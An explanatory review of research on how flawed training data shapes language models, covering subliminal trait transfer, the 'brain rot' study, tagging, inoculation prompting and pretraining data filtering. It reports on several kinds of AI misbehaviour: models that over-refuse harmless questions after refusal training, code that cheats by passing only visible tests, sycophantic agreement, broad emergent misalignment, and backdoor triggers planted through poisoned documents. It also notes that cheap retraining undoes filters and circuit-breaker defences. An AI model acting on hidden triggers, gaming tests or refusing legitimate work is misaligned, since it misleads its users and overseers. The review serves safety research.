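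In language models, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. It disappeared when they used full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, or when the add-on was too small or too large. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in three models after full fine-tuning. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear how these results apply to GPT-4o.

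Transfer also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained one student to love wolves with Qwen's standard introduction in its prompt. When tested with the same introduction, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without the introduction, it mentioned them in 12.9%. As with the insecure code, a test that doesn't resemble the training data could miss the trait.

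A developer can stop harmless-looking number lists from passing a teacher model's trait to a student by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Its explanation is that the teacher encodes the trait in small statistical quirks, much as a random network would, so only a student with the same internal structure can recover the trait from them.

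### Popular posts and "brain rot"

The "brain rot" study tested text with no hidden signal and often no factual error. Xing and colleagues further trained four existing models on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter/X posts, then gave them ordinary instruction tuning. They tested two definitions of junk. The first was short, popular posts, and the second was posts with superficial topics and attention-seeking language. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B under the first definition, with long, unpopular posts making up the rest of each mixture.

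| Share of short, popular posts | Science questions (higher is better) | Long documents (higher is better) | Risk on harmful instructions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

A 20% share of popular posts did almost no harm compared with a mixture that had none. Under the second definition of junk, replacing a fifth of it with better posts restored accuracy on the science questions. This is what one would expect from dilution, and it makes the study weak evidence that a little junk ruins a model. The heavy damage came when junk made up most or all of the last stretch of pretraining.

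Some of the other results are hard to interpret. The score for psychopathic answers on a personality test was 2.2 before training, 39.7 after training on the unpopular posts and 75.7 after training on the popular ones. When popular posts made up 50% of the training data, the score was 29.4, lower than with no popular posts. Such jumps suggest that the test is unstable or that almost any training on posts disturbs the score.

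In the study, Llama gave no reasoning in 84% of the science answers it got wrong after junk training. It may have learned to write briefly, as people do in short posts. Asking Llama to criticise and correct its own answers did not help, but criticism from GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, reduced skipped reasoning to roughly its level before the junk training. This shows that Llama could still reason when prompted well, although GPT-4o mini also supplied outside knowledge.

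Xing and colleagues describe the damage as lasting because more training did not fully repair it. After training on 50,000 instruction examples, the model was still 17.3 points below its original score on the science questions, compared with 20.0 points below it before the repair. These examples were general, and the researchers did not try ones aimed at restoring step-by-step reasoning.

Xing and colleagues have also made their claims more cautious. An earlier version of their paper presented the experiments as a way "to causally isolate data quality". The revised paper is subtitled a pilot study, limits its findings to Twitter/X and often describes them as associations. The results suggest that further training on only short, popular posts can damage a finished model. The study did not test whether the same posts would do harm if scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

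### Comparing the cases

The cases differ most in how easily a developer could notice the bad data and in how much of it was needed.

| Flawed data | How consistent is it? | Could a reviewer detect it? | Stage tested | Share that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code or wrong advice | Every bad example has the same kind of fault | Yes, by checking the answers, though a toxicity filter would miss it | Fine-tuning | 25% to 75% on standard tests, 5% with cues from the training data |
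| Planted documents | The same behaviour always follows the same phrase | Yes in principle, but they are very rare | Pretraining and fine-tuning | A few hundred documents, whatever the total |
| Number lists from a biased teacher | A faint statistical bias runs through the lists | Not by reading them | Fine-tuning | All of the fine-tuning data |
| Short, popular posts | They share a style, not an error | Easily, by length and popularity | Further pretraining of a finished model | 50% or more for clear harm |

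Consistency is the most common feature of flawed data that does harm in small amounts. Planted documents, bad advice and biased number lists each push the model repeatedly in the same direction, so averaging strengthens their effect instead of removing it. The posts don't share a common error, but they are consistently short, and the model seems to have learned to be brief.

Flawed data's share of all training data is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Six thousand bad answers or a million tokens of posts are tiny next to the text used in pretraining, but they made up all the data in a late stage of training, and little or no later training counteracted them. Within that stage, the share of bad data mattered a good deal. Planted documents are the exception. They can do harm even when mixed with ordinary text, because that text never contains the planted phrase and so provides no counterexamples.

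Careful review would catch many of the faults in code and advice, and a simple rule would remove most of the posts. To filter the number lists, a developer would need to know which model wrote them, whether that model had an unwanted trait, and whether it shared its starting weights with the model being trained.

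## Labelling bad data instead of removing it

Developers can also keep bad text in the training data and label it, so that the model can learn to produce such text only after the label. The label is usually a tag based on a classifier's score during pretraining, but it can be an ordinary instruction during fine-tuning.

### Tags in pretraining

Suppose 100 of 1,000 forum replies contain an insult. A model that learned them perfectly would write an insult 10% of the time. Now suppose a classifier tags each reply as good or bad, but misses 10 insults and wrongly tags 45 civil replies as bad.

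| Replies | Insults | Civil | Chance of an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged bad | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Tagged good | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The tags don't change the total number of insults, so the rates must satisfy

$$p(\text{insult}) = p(\text{bad tag})\,p(\text{insult}\mid\text{bad tag}) + p(\text{good tag})\,p(\text{insult}\mid\text{good tag})$$

When more of the insults follow the bad tag, fewer follow the good one. If the developer starts every prompt with the good tag, the rate of insults falls from 10% to 1.2%.

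Deleting the 135 flagged replies would also bring the rate down to 1.2%. With tags, the model still learns from those replies, including the 45 civil ones. But it also learns to write insults, and anyone who can add the bad tag can make it produce them. Without any tag, the rate may go back up to about 10%.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this method, called conditional training, on models with 124 million parameters. They scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text for toxicity and put a good or bad marker in front of it. When prompted with the good marker, the model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. They ran similar tests on personal information and on Python code that breaks style rules. Filtering also worked in all three tests, but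 it damaged general ability more than conditional training did in the tests on personal information and code.

The markers worked better when they were present throughout pretraining than when they were introduced halfway. On personal information, the scores were 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively, where lower is better. But the protection was far from complete. The model's text got steadily worse over ten rounds of automated attacks, with no sign of levelling off.

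In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and tagged about a third of the text in plain English, with tags such as "This is a non-toxic post." They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. Replacing the most toxic 4% of the text with non-toxic text lowered this rate by 17%, while tagging lowered it by 61%.

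Nearly all of that benefit depended on putting the non-toxic tag in the prompt. Without it, the reduction shrank by about 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than filtering achieved. The tagged models were also slightly better than ordinary ones at recognising offensive text, whereas Longpre and colleagues had found that removing toxic pages made models worse at this.

### How inoculation prompting works

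Fine-tuning data often contains a wanted and an unwanted behaviour in the same answer, so deleting answers with the unwanted behaviour would also remove examples of the wanted one. In October 2025, two groups published the same remedy, which they called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, trains on the data as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

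In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the training answer explains in capitalised Spanish that she sold 72 in total. A developer who wants the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish adds the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem and leaves the problems and answers unchanged.

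After this training, GPT-4.1 almost never answered new questions in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. A smaller Qwen model was less consistent, writing capitalised English 35% of the time with a standard prompt and 75% of the time when the prompt also asked it to be concise. Qwen was more consistent when the training instruction asked for capitals instead, answering in ordinary lower-case Spanish at least 96% of the time.

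Tan and colleagues then tried to stop narrow sets of bad examples from causing emergent misalignment. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, and odd tastes in art and music. This greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, although the models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

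The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested four cases in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

| Model | Wanted skill | Flaw in the training answers | Result when the instruction was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing Python programs | The code passes only the visible test | With two of four instructions, the model did better than before training |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always get high ratings | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
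| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | The answer always agrees with the user | Most instructions saying the user was right made the model agree with fewer wrong answers |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuading people on Reddit | The replies are abusive | Four of five instructions reduced abuse more than a safety instruction at the time of use |

The first result is surprising because every program in the training data was an example of cheating. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these programs.

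The effect can be large. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on flattering answers and rated its flattery from 0 to 100. The model scored 94.1 after ordinary training and an average of 5.6 across nine inoculation prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in reinforcement learning on its own models, where it reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75 to 90%. The paper also notes a risk specific to reinforcement learning. The model writes its own training answers, so asking it to cheat can lead it to cheat more often during training.

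### Why asking for the flaw can prevent it

The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the flaw, so training has less to change. Suppose half the training answers contain an insult, and the model starts out insulting people 1% of the time. Training then has to make insults 50 times as likely. If an instruction raises the initial rate to 40%, training only has to make insults 1.25 times as likely. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) states this idea mathematically and extends it to preference training.

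Wichers and colleagues use a similar model to predict the result. Let $b$ be the model's score for the flaw before training, $s$ its score before training when the prompt contains the instruction, and $t$ the score of the training answers. After training, the score without the instruction should be

$$b + k\,(t - s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose $b$ is 5, $t$ is 80 and $k$ is 1. Without an instruction, $s$ equals $b$ and the final score is 80. With an instruction that raises $s$ to 70, the final score is 15. In a small test of eight traits, such as brevity and optimism, $k$ was usually close to 1.

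The formula implies that instructions that bring out the flaw more strongly should protect better. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the flaw before training and compared that with the protection it gave. The correlation was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for Reddit replies, and 0.57 each for agreement with the user and a coding test with another model, Mixtral. Developers can therefore screen instructions with little compute before training.

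There were exceptions. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat on programs, but they still protected it. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

### Comparing inoculation with steering

Grant and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing inoculation prompting with preventative steering, in which the developer adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Both methods supply the trait from outside, so one might expect them to work the same way.

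The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers written by an "evil" persona. Before training, they measured the loss on those answers and how far the training signal pointed along the model's "evil" direction, where a positive value means that training strengthens the trait.

| Protection | Loss on evil answers | Training signal along the evil direction | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
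| None | 3.70 | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.83 | 0.0145 | About 87 |
| Inoculation prompts | 3.36 | 0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | 3.97 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

Inoculation prompts made the evil answers less surprising and removed almost all of the training signal's push towards evil, which supports the usual explanation. Neutral prompts did neither and barely protected the model, so it isn't enough for the training prompt to differ from the one people use later.

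Preventative steering gave about the same protection but raised the loss. It added more of the trait than was needed to fit the data, so training moved the model away from the trait. A defence of this kind can therefore work without lowering the loss.

The signal along the evil direction doesn't explain inoculation either. When the researchers removed that part of the signal during training with inoculation prompts, the evil score hardly changed (from 1.2 to 1.1). With preventative steering, removing it raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. Inoculation must therefore work mainly through other changes in the training signal, which the researchers describe as more diffuse. Training may still have less to change, but nobody has identified which changes matter.

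Inoculation is better at preventing a bad trait than at removing one. Grant and colleagues took a model that was already evil and trained it further on evil answers. Compared with unprotected training, preventative steering lowered the model's score by 61.0 points, while inoculation lowered it by only 0.7. Using one fixed inoculation prompt instead of choosing randomly among three helped somewhat with a milder version of the trait.

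### Behaviour that returns and skills that disappear

Inoculation ties bad behaviour to an instruction, much as a tag does, but other prompts can still bring it back. When Tan and colleagues inoculated a model trained on insecure code and then told it "You write secure code", some broad misalignment returned, even though the prompt asks for the opposite of the flaw.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with insecure code, a Hitler persona and obvious lies. Prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even if they were harmless or meant the opposite. Training on insecure code requested for teaching had seemed safe, but GPT-4.1 trained this way became misaligned when the test prompt also mentioned teaching.

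The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so this matters for Anthropic's use of the method.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity between these states predicted the effect better than similarity in the prompts' wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

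Inoculation can also block wanted behaviour. When Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil answers in capitals, a model trained without inoculation wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 54.8% for a model trained with a random choice among three inoculation prompts. A single fixed prompt prevented nearly all the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

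The formula suggests that one reason is that an instruction that also brings out the wanted trait leaves the model less of it to learn. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction asking for playful answers. The model learned neither trait, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. When the training answers were playful and brief, an instruction asking for brief answers barely reduced how playful the model became.

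### Showing the model some clean examples

One repair is to inoculate only the answers that show the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which 95% of the answers showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait and 5% showed only the wanted one. They paired the mixed answers with the inoculation prompt and the clean answers with a variety of ordinary prompts. They also repeated the clean answers until these made up 25% of the training examples.

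Across six combinations of model and traits, this method reduced unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than standard inoculation. Repeating the clean answers explained only part of the improvement, since standard inoculation with the same repetition did worse. The method still helped when the clean set was only 1%.

Putting mixed answers among the clean ones by mistake substantially increased unwanted behaviour, but putting the inoculation prompt on clean answers made little difference. A developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore add the prompt.

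The unwanted behaviour could still appear when someone asked for it. Replacing some of the mixed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened this effect, roughly in proportion to the number replaced. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) more directly trains an inoculated model to give its ordinary answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

### Adapters and special tokens

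Inoculation prompts work poorly if the model can't or won't follow them. Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained it on separate examples that showed only the unwanted trait. They then froze it, attached it to the model and trained a second adapter on the mixed data. Finally, they discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

In one test, all the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the model didn't know. The goal was to teach the model French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt couldn't make the model write in the cipher, and it didn't stop the model from learning the cipher during training. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it saw no unencoded French during this training.

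Adapters also reduced the number of unexpected prompts that could bring the unwanted behaviour back. But the simplest version kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting, and versions that kept more tended to suppress the unwanted behaviour less. Across nine tests, the margins of error were too wide to show how much adapters improve on the alternatives.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the model before post-training. They invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents about this mode. The documents describe AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode for research purposes but behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, telling it in the prompt that it was in quarantine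 mode.

Without that prompt, the prepared model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for an unprepared model. On six broader tests, their average misalignment rates were 17% and 41%. A model that saw the quarantine prompt during fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents showed no improvement, so the protection came from the documents' content.

Ordinary inoculation prompting took far less work than the quarantine and reduced risky advice further. It reduced broad misalignment about as much and preserved more of the wanted writing styles. The quarantine was also incomplete, since prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning raised misalignment even without the token. The quarantine method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

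### What a developer has to know

Tagging pretraining data requires a score for every passage, just as filtering does, so it doesn't help with flaws that the classifier can't detect. If the classifier misses an insult, it will tag the insult as good, and the model will learn to write it in normal use.

If the whole dataset has the same flaw, a developer using inoculation prompting has to be able to describe the flaw but doesn't have to find individual examples of it. Wichers and colleagues added inoculation prompts to clean data and found no significant loss of the skills they were teaching, although the Reddit model became worse at following instructions in general.

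When good and bad examples are separate, the developer may have to know which is which. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of Spanish and French answers. To make it answer in French, they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only. In another test, they didn't need to know which examples were bad. Half of a set of programming examples contained a secret trigger followed by insecure code. The researchers added an instruction to every example to be malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". This greatly weakened the trigger's effect, even though the instruction didn't name the trigger. They still had to suspect that the data contained a trigger, because an instruction that only called the model evil weakened the effect much less.

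A flaw that nobody suspects is harder to inoculate against. Tan and colleagues tested inoculation on number lists written by a model with a preference for owls. Training on the lists raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Instructions that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one telling the model to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not.

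## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Labeling bad text leaves it in the training data, so the model still learns what it contains. That may be acceptable for insults, but a developer may prefer that the model never learn information that could help someone build a weapon. Experiments on removing such information provide the strongest evidence for data filtering.

These experiments matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its model's weights private can check every request and answer. Users of an open-weight model can run it without those checks, and further training can undo its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* reports that earlier defences designed to survive retraining failed within several hundred training steps.

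### A keyword list and a classifier

Researchers from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published that study in August 2025. They tried to keep models from learning biology related to weapons. As a harmless stand-in for this knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related science, and 24,453 documents on the same subjects.

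Their filter has two stages. The first searches each page for keywords that a language model drew from those documents. About 92% of pages contain fewer than two of the keywords and stay in the training data without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the remaining pages and removes those that look more like the worrying documents than like ordinary biology. Because the keyword search takes little computing power and leaves few pages to read, the classifier needed only an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used for training.

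The strong filter removed every page that the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. It discarded 8.4% of the pretraining pages and 9.4% of the midtraining pages. A weaker filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 5.0% of the pages and replaced them with pages the classifier had cleared. The researchers kept both filters simple and chose to lose some good pages rather than miss bad ones.

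They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that the filtered models trained for as long as the unfiltered one.

### Near-chance scores and slow relearning

WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. So the researchers dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model scores each possible answer separately, without being shown the others.

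On the harder version, the filtered models scored close to chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but retained more of the unwanted knowledge than models protected by circuit breaking, the post-training defence that scrambles activations on harmful material. The researchers saw no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models resisted retraining on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences did. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon broke the circuit-breaking defence, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores. This would make sense if circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, while a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

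Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with other defences, but not in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming that suitable training text is already available. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that the extra computing is cheap but argues that the text may be expensive. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect.

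The explanation for the slow relearning is also disputed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report short experiments in which the filtered model lost its extra resistance although its knowledge had not changed. They conclude that missing information alone cannot guarantee slow relearning. This weakens the case for relying on filtering after a model's release, but it does not cast doubt on the near-chance scores.

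Anthropic tested a similar filter on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 33% reduction in harmful capability. The model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The result is in the same direction as that of *Deep Ignorance*, but the test is weak because the model knew so little even without the filter.

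Developers already use such filters. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model says the company reused its weapons-related filters from GPT-4o. The article also quotes a complaint that the large companies reveal almost nothing about how they filter. Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, writes in his online notes, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that the positive findings are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He calls for public studies of how filtering works at different model sizes.

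### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes knowledge from the model, but that knowledge is still available elsewhere. To measure how much this matters, *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions generated from the abstracts of biology papers. A model given only the question had to know the answer already, while one also given the abstract could find the answer there.

The filtered models did poorly on the first test and well on the second. They had learned enough ordinary biology and English to use the information once they had it. Circuit-breaking models resisted answering even when given the abstract, so each defence compensates for the other's weaknesses. Combining them also protected better against prompts containing example answers than filtering alone. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

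Filtering is seriously limited as a safeguard for a model that can search the web, because the model can look up what was removed. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person with the same search tool could find the same page, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring for a single fact on one page than for a task that requires finding, comparing and applying many sources, which is where an assistant saves the most work.

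A company with private weights could benefit from the same limit. It could train one filtered model for all users and connect it to a restricted scientific database only for approved ones, such as vaccine researchers.

Besides filtering out dangerous knowledge, the researchers tried teaching the models false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice, and the other altered the text radically and kept returning to school-level cell biology. Mixing these documents into midtraining seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

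Models should not be able to learn true facts from false ones, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing. A text with wrong details still shows which terms belong together and what a plausible answer looks like. Claude had also rewritten each document separately, so the errors probably did not give the models a consistent false belief.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

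Dangerous or unwanted information often appears on pages about something else. An article on water-saving farms might mention food poisoning in one sentence. A document filter must either discard the whole article or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted tokens.

The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

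To find the medical tokens, the researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to identify about 600 features in one of Google's Gemma models that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to suitable neighbouring tokens so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier, which needed little enough compute to run on all the training data.

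They tested two ways of using its labels. In loss masking, the model reads medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

Their main measure is a compute slowdown. Let $C$ be the compute used to train the filtered model and $C'$ the compute at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. Then

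$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both figures grew with model size because, as models got larger, unfiltered ones improved at medicine faster than filtered ones.

A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss fell with the 0.05 power of compute, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss about 19% higher. The 7,000 figure may also involve extrapolation. The researchers scaled training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. One 7,000th of the largest model's compute would therefore train a model of about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest one they studied.

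Question-answering tests support the same conclusion without this difficulty. Filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token removal also cut the rate of correct answers at least tenfold when models answered health questions in their own words. Some answers were nonsense ("Bone cysts are a type of bacteria"), and others were fluent but false. The models lost a little ability in biology and none in less related subjects.

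### Filter errors and thresholds

Every filter misses some pages it should remove and removes some it should keep. The developer sets the balance between these errors by choosing a threshold on the classifier's score.

Suppose a collection has a million pages, 10,000 of them dangerous. A filter with a lenient threshold might catch 80% of the dangerous pages and wrongly flag 1% of the others, which would leave 2,000 dangerous pages and remove 9,900 harmless ones. With a strict threshold, it might catch 99% and wrongly flag 20%, which would leave 100 dangerous pages and remove 198,000 harmless ones. The strict filter leaves a twentieth as many dangerous pages and still keeps four-fifths of the harmless ones.

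Rathi and Radford found that this trade becomes more attractive as models grow. They varied the share of tokens removed and trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each setting. Stricter filters brought the larger models closer to the goal of predicting medical text poorly and other text well. They suggest that a large model can learn general subjects from the remaining text but has almost nothing from which to learn medicine. Strict filters still made the models somewhat worse at everything.

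The harmless pages that a filter removes mostly come from subjects close to the dangerous one. When Chen and colleagues set their weapons filter too strictly, the main damage was to ordinary chemistry and biology. One way to limit the damage is to replace the discarded pages with cleared ones from the same field, as *Deep Ignorance* did with its weaker filter.

Missed pages are the greater danger to the method. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by flipping some of its decisions at random. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and each further rise did less additional harm. Their best classifier achieved its 7,000-fold slowdown despite disagreeing with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. But random flips are a mild test in one respect, because a real classifier may miss every page that discusses a subject in unfamiliar words, and the model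 could then learn consistent information from those pages.

Rathi and Radford trained a small, weak classifier and used its labels to train a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one at the token level but did worse at the document level. Giving every token the label of its document worked nearly as well as labelling tokens individually, which would help in fields where detailed labels are hard to obtain.

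A classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues built, a large model following written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1 on artificial test documents. A smaller trained classifier scored 0.94. Running the large model on everything was too expensive, so the researchers used it only to recheck pages the smaller one had flagged. This combination slightly increased weapons knowledge in the model trained on the filtered data, while the smaller classifier worked well alone. The test documents probably did not look much like real web pages.

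### How durable is the advantage?

Token filtering looks less effective when measured by retraining than by the 7,000-fold figure. In Rathi and Radford's study, the largest model needed about nine times as much text to relearn medicine after token removal as after document filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison with their own models and found a much smaller advantage. They also tested a method that suppresses the unwanted subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

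| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Token filtering made relearning 1.3 to 2.2 times as hard as document filtering. Adding suppression made it 20 times as hard for the largest model and modestly reduced its performance in biology. Suppression uses the dangerous documents as examples of what not to predict, so these documents made the model safer even though the unwanted trait was knowledge. This differs from leaving them in the training data, because the model was never trained to imitate them.

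All these token counts are small. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. The counts are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because they are based on loss on medical articles, which partly measures familiarity with the articles' style, and a model can learn style quickly. On medical questions, the suppressed model stayed worse than the document-filtered one throughout a longer test.

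Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had a similarly strong but cheaply reversible effect on models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The damage to predictions about viruses grew with model size, while predictions about other proteins barely changed. Retraining on the removed data restored the lost ability. This cost more for larger models, but at most about $80, which someone with access to the data could easily afford.

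Rathi and Radford warn that the favourable trend with size may not continue in larger models. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few pages a filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and the largest in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion, so the results of neither study rule this out for leading models.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

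Removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, so removing medical text might make them worse at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then asking them new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. Loss masking gave slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering. The document-filtered model generalised poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

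Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token removal to how easily a model can tell tokens it has seen from those it hasn't. A model that has never trained on medical terms can learn to refuse whenever they appear. It can't do the same with toxicity because the words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences, so it has to judge how they are used. Document filtering probably leaves many medical terms in pages about other subjects, which would make seen and unseen tokens harder to tell apart. This may be why document filtering did poorly, but Rathi and Radford don't test that explanation.

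The explanation predicts that a filtered model will struggle to make distinctions within the removed subject, and the researchers found that it did. Probes trained to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease worked less well on the filtered models. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

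That limitation helps explain why another study seems to show the opposite. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, took finished models that already knew hazardous biology and trained them further on text in which a special token marked the hazardous sentences. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. Only the company running the model is supposed to use the token.

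With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%, mostly because the model refused to answer. The average score on harmless subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP-Bio score further, to 1.9%, but the average on harmless subjects dropped to 47.9% because the model refused too many harmless questions.

The researchers then varied the share of hazardous questions for which training supplied the correct answer. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless virology questions. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs), and the study included no model pretrained on filtered data. Still, the result suggests that a model needs knowledge of a subject to make fine distinctions within it, but not to refuse the whole subject. The method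 is unsuitable for open-weight models because it leaves all the knowledge in place.

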